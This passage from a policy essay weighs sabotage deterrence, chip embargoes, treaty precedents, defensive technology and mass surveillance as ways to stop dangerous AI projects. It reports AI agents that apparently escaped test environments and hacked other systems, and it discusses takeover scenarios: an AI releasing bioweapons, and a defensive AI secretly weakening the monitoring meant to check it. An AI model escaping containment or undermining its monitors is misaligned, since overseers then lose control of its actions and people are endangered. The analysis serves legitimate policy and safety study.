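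Inspections would help, but the plan relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because without inspections a state doesn't know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets instead, such as ordinary industry, but that would be closer to blackmail.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last undamaged one. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably destroyed only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going, but more slowly. A project that would take two years without interruption still finishes after four if sabotage takes three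 months out of every six.

The threat of delay may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, because such a state will accept a high chance of failure. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, add that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a determined racer, because it would slow the project, make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the racer to spend money on protection.

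If that protection worked, however, it would undermine the scheme. A state might move its chips underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to reveal the state's intentions and to take so much time and money that the state would fall behind. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could resist hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore works best if everyone leaves their projects somewhat exposed. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter might favour. But a reckless group would also find it easier to steal a model from a poorly defended company.

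The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger comes from the race itself, since rivals would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make them less likely to misjudge each other. That is a good argument for talking, but each attack still has to be worth the risk. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a strike has a 50% chance of ending it permanently. The strike removes five percentage points of risk, so it makes survival more likely only if its chance of causing an equally deadly war is below 5%. A strike that only delays the project removes less risk, or none if nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer.

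Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more at about 25%. Delaney assumes the United States is in the lead and multiplies three personal judgements: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then do enough damage to cause the delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25).

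Rehman and colleagues also call the threats coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate the world is the coercive act and stopping it is self-defence. This defence is stronger, by the test applied earlier to penalties, if the state making the threat accepts the same limit. Accepting the limit would probably also get a better result. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own, but to be more open to a deal if China offers to slow down too.

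MIRI would set the limit earlier, at an activity that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits. MAIM would become much like the draft treaty if it adopted such limits and inspections, with the threat of attack behind both.

### Withholding chips

A leading country or bloc can also enforce rules by controlling supplies that other countries need. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration of suppliers to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which it can do without attacking anyone or sending inspectors into China.

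Exclusion works best when the excluded country can join on attractive terms. The Montreal Protocol, which banned CFC-11, also restricted members' trade in such chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and every country eventually joined, partly because substitutes were fairly cheap. Scher and colleagues rely on the same incentive, since members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while non-members would get none.

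The American controls offer China no such bargain. China cannot get the chips back by accepting a set of AI safety rules, so it has good reason to smuggle them and to build its own chip industry. As that industry improves, the United States has less left to withhold. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries depend on (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

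The country in control may have other priorities, such as raising money, and a rule it will relax for money is a poor deterrent to anyone who can pay. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its powerful H200 chips if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

Even a strict embargo delays a country for only a limited time. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency discussed earlier, a country left with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could match their present capabilities after about 15 months, if it learned the new methods. The coalition could use this time to negotiate or to work on safety. But if the leading country keeps racing, the embargo protects its lead and does little to reduce the danger.

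### The record with nuclear and chemical weapons

Governments have tried treaties, sanctions and sabotage against other weapons. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build a bomb. Inspectors later found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty rather than let them visit two suspicious sites. The United States considered an attack, but a 1994 deal froze North Korea's known plutonium production for about eight years.

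The deal then collapsed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It gave one day's notice, claiming to have served the rest of the required three months in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, when North Korea already had the bomb, and it carried out five more tests by 2017.

Scher and colleagues want departing members to surrender their chips partly because of this case. A government that leaves in order to build something forbidden is unlikely to obey, so the rule would mainly give the other members early warning that they have to act. They would still have to decide, as the United States did in 1994, whether an attack is worth the retaliation. The nuclear treaty has a fairly good record overall, since only four countries outside it have nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea). For superintelligence,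 Scher and colleagues consider even one failure too many.

Syria shows how a threat and a treaty can work together. In August 2013 its government killed hundreds of people near Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed a deal, and within weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, far more than air strikes could have destroyed safely.

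But Syria had not declared its full chemical weapons program. Its forces used sarin again in 2017, killing more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 missiles at the air base that had launched the attack. Later that year, Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate of the investigators who had blamed Syria. The United States or China could similarly use a veto on the council in MIRI's draft to protect a friendly country's AI project.

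Preventive attacks have bought anything from a few months to many years:

| Attack | Target | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor, before it began operating | No agreed figure | Iraq started a secret weapons programme |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | A reactor nearing completion | At least 17 years | The government fell in 2024 without any known attempt to build another |
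| Stuxnet on Iran, about 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed, at most about two years | Iran replaced the centrifuges and added more |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | Estimates from a few months to two years | Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium |

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 attack backfired in part. The attack forced Iraq to use a slower technical method, but it also led Saddam Hussein to begin a serious weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work.

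In Iran, the 2025 attacks damaged the plants, but it was unclear what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors soon after the attacks. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. That September, Wu reports, the American and Chinese governments were still calling on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

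Attacks can also make the target harder to monitor by ending inspections. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for Protective Actions. But Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and they stayed out for almost four years.

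A two-year delay would also achieve less against an AI project than against a nuclear one. A bomb needs about as much uranium after the delay as before, so the country has to rebuild a large plant that others may find. If AI training became six times more efficient each year, a run that needed 32,000 chips at the time of the attack would need only about 900 two years later. A project that satellites could once see would then fit in an ordinary building. This is a strong reason for the draft treaty's ban on research, since bombing data centres would solve the problem only briefly if algorithms kept improving.

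### Where things stood in December 2026

No treaty limits the training of AI models, but the European Union has some power to punish their makers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act now lets the European Commission test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay at most €600 million. By Becker's reasoning, even if a fine of that size were certain, it would not deter a company from a gamble worth several billion. Losing the European market is therefore probably the more serious penalty, though it would matter little to a developer that sells nothing there.

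The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Act doesn't apply to one of the stages at which a careless developer could do the most harm.

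In a statement on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. That list does not include penalties, so the compact would be closer to the opening stage of MIRI's plan, in which governments build trust by sharing information before they accept any limits.

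Wu reports that after a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and work faster on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called them an "AI Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Scher and colleagues recommend a hotline as one of the first steps, and it would also be useful under MAIM, where one side might mistake an accident for an attack.

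Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish basic safety rules and discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition of it. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

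A promise about military decisions would also not stop a company from training a dangerous model. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips is still unresolved, and BigGo Finance adds that the United States tightened its export restrictions just before the meeting. The United States is therefore withholding chips from China, the country whose cooperation a treaty would need most.

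Anthropic has slowed down without a rule that binds its competitors to do the same. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The pause may still make Anthropic's own model safer. Postponing dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks would require the other leading developers to wait too, and Anthropic cannot make them.

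## Defensive technology as a substitute for policing

Treaties, sanctions and sabotage all require a coalition to find the people behind a dangerous project and make them stop. The coalition could instead try to limit the harm the project does. If most buildings cleaned their air well enough, a secretly engineered virus might die out after a few infections. Removing the flaws from a power station's software would prevent a hostile AI from using them to break in. Such defences work against careless, mistaken and malicious people, and nobody has to identify those people beforehand.

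Defence can also make policing easier. In the earlier example of 100 independent attempts, cutting each attempt's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would help roughly as much as intercepting 90% of the attempts. Doing both would raise the chance of survival to about 90%.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing or withstanding it. Analysts often express it as a ratio. If a state has to spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio may change when both sides spend more.

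In one of their examples, an invader attacks a border with ten crossing points, each with room for one division, and needs a local advantage of more than two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division at each point, and the attacker can send a whole division to each of two points and get 1.2 divisions through after losses. If each side has five divisions, the defender has half a division at each point, which is just enough to stop the attack.

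The same thing can happen with software. Attackers prize "zero days", flaws that they know about and the software's developers don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find x of them at random. On average, the attackers have

x × (100 − x) / 100

flaws that the defenders have missed. This number rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders find it. The last column of the table shows the results if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

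| Flaws each side finds | Left for attackers if defenders repair all they find | Left for attackers if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, better tools for finding flaws help attackers, no matter how good the tools become. More searching by both sides can help defenders only if they repair more than half.

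The model leaves out the new flaws that developers add whenever they write more code. It also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If they used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would help the defenders.

They expect growing investment to favour attack at first, while there are gaps to exploit, and defence later, if defenders can eventually cover every point well enough to stop an attack there. Missile defence probably doesn't work this way. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of success. On average, two out of ten missiles get through, or 20 out of 100. The ship can't solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If a single missile could kill everyone, larger arsenals on both sides would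 make matters worse.

### Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". Decentralization and democracy matter as much to him as defence. He thinks small communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, as they do in Switzerland, but that when attack is easy, people must either live with the constant risk of catastrophe or accept the rule of whoever offers to protect them.

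Buterin contrasts this with the "freedom tag", the wearable camera and microphone from Bostrom's Panopticon. He objects that the people running such a system can be dangerous too. He also blames centralised authority for some mistakes during the Covid pandemic, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

A second essay, Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), says the aim is to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. An air filter, for example, protects everyone in a room without identifying any of them. A device that tells people they are infected, however, also produces medical data, which Buterin hopes cryptography can keep private.

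The objection he finds most compelling, raised by AI safety researchers, is that these technologies could take decades to spread, while human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. His first answer is to make people legally liable for harm that AI causes. Liability could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to improve their security.

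If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip at once, so the bodies could not shut down just one company or country. This power is more limited than that of a government with wearable cameras, but it is still central control. Defensive acceleration therefore needs some policing in the case that worries its critics most, where dangerous AI arrives before the defences do.

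### Finding and repairing software flaws

Computer security has since provided a large test of whether AI helps defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within about a month. Mozilla, testing the same model, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

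Repairs were slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos flagged about 6,200 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Security experts checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75, or about 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

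That is far below the half that defenders need in the simple model. The count was early, though, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks the count missed some repairs that developers made without announcing them. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, they used a publicly available Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws.

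The later evidence is mixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could count only 217 repairs after seven months, despite thousands of reports. His count misses some of the repairs that Mythos led to, since Mozilla alone made more than 217, but it suggests that many reported flaws had still not been fixed.

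*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is more encouraging about large companies. It compares American technology firms that had access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

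That share fell because the number of disclosed flaws grew while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, so the fall doesn't mean that attacks became rarer. If attackers exploit three flaws out of 100, and later three out of 300, the share falls by two thirds but the attackers are no worse off. Mosk's result is still good news, because disclosing a flaw can help attackers as well as defenders, and there was no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. Other companies may have benefited too, because independent researchers who sell their discoveries reported about half as many flaws to the firms with Mythos and more to everyone else.

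Attackers are also getting faster. Open-source developers usually keep a flaw secret until they have repaired it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before a repair was public. If that is enough, secrecy protects users for much less time. Flaws found by AI may also be more dangerous. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that they are more likely than others to let attackers run their own programs on someone else's computer.

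Defenders have one lasting advantage because a repaired flaw is gone for good. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, security expert Schneier expects AI to make software much safer eventually, as developers use it to remove flaws before release, but only after a deluge of attacks. This matches the rise and fall in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Buterin similarly expected in 2025 that an attacker with the only superhuman tool for finding flaws would do a lot of damage at first, but that defenders would win once everyone had such a tool.

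Instead of searching for individual flaws, developers could also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, any one of which could be enough for an attacker. According to the cryptocurrency news site Bankless, Buterin argued in May 2026 that AI would make such proofs much easier to produce. In the design he prefers, according to a summary carried by the crypto exchange MEXC, a small, verified core would handle anything critical and everything else would run with few permissions. But a proof depends on its assumptions, so it can miss a hardware fault or a mistake in the specification.

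### Stopping a pandemic without finding its maker

Biological defences haven't had a comparable test, so the case for them rests mostly on estimates. Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worst ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and then activates them with a chemical spray.

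Several kinds of defence could interrupt such an attack:

| Defence | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Customers trying to buy genetic material for a known pathogen | People who don't need to order it |
| Cleaning indoor air | Much of the spread of airborne diseases | Diseases that spread in other ways |
| Early detection | Silent spread, if people respond to the warning | Harm done before the warning |
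| Vaccines | Later infections and deaths | People infected before the vaccine is ready |

DNA screening acts earliest. It is also the closest to policing, because it involves monitoring the customers of a few companies. The other three defenses help even if nobody knows where the disease came from.

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Buterin guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and isolation could cut it by another factor of three, and strengthening people's immune defences could add a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Measles is one of the most infectious diseases, and each case infects 12–18 others when nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to about one or fewer. Buterin's overall range is 10-fold to 20-fold, however, and with a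 10-fold reduction each case of measles would still infect more than one person.

These gains depend on nearly everyone having the equipment. Suppose cleaner air cuts transmission fourfold in the buildings where 80% of infections happen, and does nothing elsewhere. Total transmission then falls to 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40% of what it was, which is a 2.5-fold reduction instead of a fourfold one.

Even this could delay the spread of a disease considerably. If each case infects three other people every six days, 100 new infections will lead to about 5.9 million in the round 60 days later. If cleaner air lowers the number each case infects to 1.2, that round will have about 620. But the first Covid vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 11 months even the slower outbreak could grow more than 20,000-fold. Air cleaning would therefore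 have to be combined with much faster vaccines, or with enough testing and isolation to bring the average number of people each case infects below one.

Early detection matters most against a disease without symptoms. The standard PCR test finds only genetic sequences its designers already know. Buterin wants sensors that can read unfamiliar sequences from the environment. He doubts that a biological weapon could infect the whole world unnoticed if enough of these sensors were in place.

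Buterin claims that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage a powerful AI from trying such an attack, though he doesn't promise that people would come through it unharmed. This might work on an AI with a lot to lose, but not on Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", for whom a partial success could be enough. Buterin also admits that these defences don't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms.

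An AI could also attack the defences, for example by hacking the air sensors or persuading people that they don't need any. Buterin's plan therefore requires secure computers, local control over physical security, and AI assistants that work for their users and warn them about manipulation. He suggests giving such assistants to politicians and officials first, since equipping everyone would take longer.

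### Aligned AI as a defender

Many of these defences would need AI to run them. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, because both have to understand the same systems and look for the same weaknesses. Formal verification may be an exception. If the thesis is right, the coalition can't use a weak AI to defend against a strong one, and it has to solve alignment before relying on this kind of defence.

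A defender that does what its owners want also has to obey the law, while its opponent can steal money, hijack computers and blackmail people. The 2025 essay that described the "many-to-one" problem considers five legal forms that a defensive AI could take:

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few powers outside those systems |
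| Police | Act against criminals | Has to wait for a crime, and stops at the border |
| Army | Act against foreign enemies | Could start a war, and normally can't act against its own citizens |
| Security service | Act in secret, at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to conflict |
| Sovereign, or an adviser to one | Do anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

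How soon defenders can act also depends on the AI's owner. A company that has lost control of its AI would probably welcome help in shutting it down. If the owner wants the AI to take over, or doesn't believe it is dangerous, the defenders may have to wait until the AI breaks the law. The police would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but those powers could threaten the people they were meant to protect.

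The law also gives defenders some advantages. They can raise money openly, hire staff, work with the authorities and ask the public for help.

The same essay argues, more worryingly, that losing in one domain can mean losing everything. As with detecting AI projects, several imperfect layers of defense can make a single domain quite safe, but an attacker can choose which domain to attack. If defenders have a 95% chance of holding each of five domains, and losing any one would be fatal, their chance of holding all five is only about 77%.

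The essay calls this a theorem, but it is true almost by definition, since it applies only to domains where a single victory is enough for a takeover. Identifying those domains is harder. An AI that breaks into a bank still has to turn the money into power, and defenders elsewhere may stop it, while an AI that releases a sufficiently deadly pathogen might not need a second victory.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He argues that the damage a misaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's current weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. If aligned systems had far more resources than unaligned ones, they could restrain the unaligned systems much as police and armies now restrain criminals and rogue states. Barak also expects aligned systems to discover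 dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

Defensive technology can substitute for policing only if countering an attack doesn't take too much more computing power than the attack itself. Suppose a coalition with 99% of the world's computing power uses 5% of its share for defence, and a rival uses its entire 1% for attack. The defenders then have almost five times as much computing power as the attackers, so they should hold out if matching each unit of attack takes fewer than five units of defence. If it takes 50, the coalition would need to use about half of its computing power for defence, and if it takes 100, even using all of it wouldn't be enough.

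Barak accepts that attackers may gain more from extra intelligence than defenders, but thinks this advantage has limits. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately hard. That is reasonable for wars and terrorism, where attackers need people and supplies, but less so for attacks using anything that copies itself. Discovering a danger first also doesn't guarantee a defence. For example, nobody in 1825 could have stopped a large asteroid, however early they saw it.

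*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* doubts that the majority would act in time. In its scenario, many people own an AI that can improve itself. The most ruthless owner could tell theirs to hide, build factories in secret and attack before anyone else did. More decent owners would be slower to risk mass destruction, so the worst person might strike first and win. One reader replied that if a first strike is effective, a well-meaning group could use one to stop others from building such systems. That is true, but the group would have to be willing to strike, and the essay argues that careful people tend to put this off.

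Barak's majority could still win if attackers needed a long time to prepare and left traces while preparing. He considers detection more important than prevention and wants developers to reserve a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing power for safety, including monitoring. If hidden attackers could succeed within hours, a coalition might not be able to use its larger resources in time.

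The defenders also have to be trustworthy. An AI that guards hospitals, power stations and laboratories has access to all of them, so if it secretly weakened the monitoring meant to keep it in check, it could do more harm than most outside attackers. Using several independently built defenders would reduce this risk and make the coalition less dependent on one company's AI.

### Dangers that defence cannot remove

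There is no known protection against some reckless acts. If vacuum decay is possible, the only defence is to stop anyone from setting it off. For other dangers, such as mirror life, a defence may be possible but take years to develop. Until it is ready, the coalition has to use whatever inspections and policing it takes to keep people from making the weapon.

Defensive technology also does little against someone who uses up a shared resource. The reckless fleet on the lake doesn't break into anything or injure anyone, so the other fleets have no attack to block. They could fence a fish farm, but not open water. Similarly, sunscreen can protect people from some of the extra ultraviolet light that CFC-11 lets through, but farmers can't put it on their crops.

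Technology can still reduce the temptation to take too much. Cheap substitutes helped persuade countries to give up the gases that damage the ozone layer, and farmed fish might make some fishing trips unprofitable. Substitutes work when people only want a product, such as foam or food, and will choose the cheaper option. An actor that wants the resource itself, as Carlsmith's locusts do, would take the substitute and keep fishing, so the other fleets would still need patrols to stop it.

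## What monitoring costs in privacy and freedom

A patrol on a lake only has to watch boats, but if anyone with a kitchen could make a weapon that killed billions, the coalition would have to watch kitchens. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a system that could do this, the High-tech Panopticon, which would watch everyone on Earth all the time. Bostrom counts the protection it would offer as one reason to build it, but leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger.

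### The freedom tag

Everyone in the Panopticon wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to identify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest people who ignore repeated warnings to stop. Wearers can take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them, as in most buildings and vehicles.

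Bostrom includes some safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. He deliberately chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people the bill would be $1.12 trillion, which is less than 1% if world output is above $112 trillion, roughly its present level. The $140 is an assumption about future prices. He thinks the system might even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But his figure covers only the expense of running the system and leaves out what people would lose by being watched, including the harm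 to innocent people who would wrongly come under suspicion.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose one person in a million is dangerous, as in the earlier estimate of the "apocalyptic residual". That makes 8,000 among 8 billion people. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

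If the police arrested everyone the detector flagged, they would jail a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even by that standard, the detector flags ten times too many innocent people. It would have to flag no more than one in 10,000.

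The result also depends on how often the detector makes a judgement. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand every day, the average person would come under suspicion about once every three years. About 170,000 officers working eight hours a day could deal with all the alarms if each took ten minutes. That is a small workforce for a system covering the whole world, so the authorities might tolerate the false alarms much more easily than the public would.

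More checking would reduce wrongful arrests. Suppose a second and a third check each clear 99% of the innocent suspects but also 1% of the dangerous ones.

| Stage | Innocent suspects | Dangerous suspects | Share of suspects who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 8,000,000 | 8,000 | 0.1% |
| After a second check | 80,000 | 7,920 | 9% |
| After a third check | 800 | 7,841 | 91% |

By the end, most of the remaining suspects are dangerous, but the checks have also missed about 160 dangerous people, which is far too many if any one of them could kill billions.

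The checks also have to use new evidence. A second AI that watches the same video will tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose half of the innocent suspects are doing something, such as chemistry at home, that looks like preparation for an attack to any viewer. Then 4 million innocent people will still be under suspicion after any number of viewings, and only one suspect in 500 will be dangerous. To clear the innocent suspects, officers would have to visit their homes or examine their purchases and messages, so reducing wrongful arrests would require more intrusion.

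Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the checking. The system would send an anonymised video to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would see the original only if at least ten of them found it suspicious. If each viewer has a 5% chance of finding an innocent video suspicious, and they judge independently, about 3% of innocent videos will reach the authorities. If the chance is 10%, more than half will. A video of a real plot that each viewer had a 20% chance of finding suspicious would almost always reach the authorities.

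But viewers may share prejudices, and so may the AI. Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* warns that surveillance systems could mistake disability-related behaviour or assistive devices for signs of danger. Airport security often flags some travellers' prosthetic limbs. If the same features keep triggering alarms, the 8 million mistakes will be spread unevenly, with some people questioned every week and others never.

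The harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. A phone call takes a few minutes of an innocent person's time, while an arrest can make them lose their job. Bostrom mentions preventive detention for anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting a city-destroying act, and a milder version that would only keep such people away from dangerous equipment. On the numbers above, someone flagged once has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which is too low for either. The coalition could begin with questions and reserve arrests for suspects who failed several checks, if an attack took long enough to prepare.

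### What people stop reading

Monitoring can reduce people's freedom even if it never flags them, because they change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to find out what people would have said or read if they had not felt watched.

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined how the news affected what people read on Wikipedia. He tracked the traffic to 48 articles on subjects that the US government associated with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the news to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%.

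Averages can mislead when traffic is already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted one trend to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. He found an immediate drop in views of more than 30%. When he left out the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%. Views of the other articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, then fell by about 26,000 a month.

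Some of this drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time. After subtracting that, Penney finds a drop of about 10%, twice the fall an earlier study found in Google searches for sensitive terms. The subtraction is rough, and he had no true control group, because the news could have affected any reader. The lasting decline is also less certain than the immediate drop, since it appears only when he leaves out the Hamas article.

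Still, the study suggests that many people avoided reading something legal. The NSA had been monitoring the internet before June 2013, but the public learned about it that month. A coalition could avoid a chilling effect by keeping its monitoring secret, but then nobody outside it could check what it was doing.

The punishment people expect also affects whether they speak freely. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models how people decide whether to speak, given how closely the authorities watch, how much dissent they tolerate and how severely they punish it. It cites research on Twitter users in Hong Kong, who deleted accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political subjects after a new national security law. In the model's terms, the law lowered tolerance and raised the severity of punishment. A coalition that punished only preparations for mass killing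 might therefore frighten people less than a government that punished criticism, even with the same surveillance, but only if people believed that the list of offences would stay short.

### What the Stasi left behind

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. By the 1980s its unofficial informers made up about 1% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

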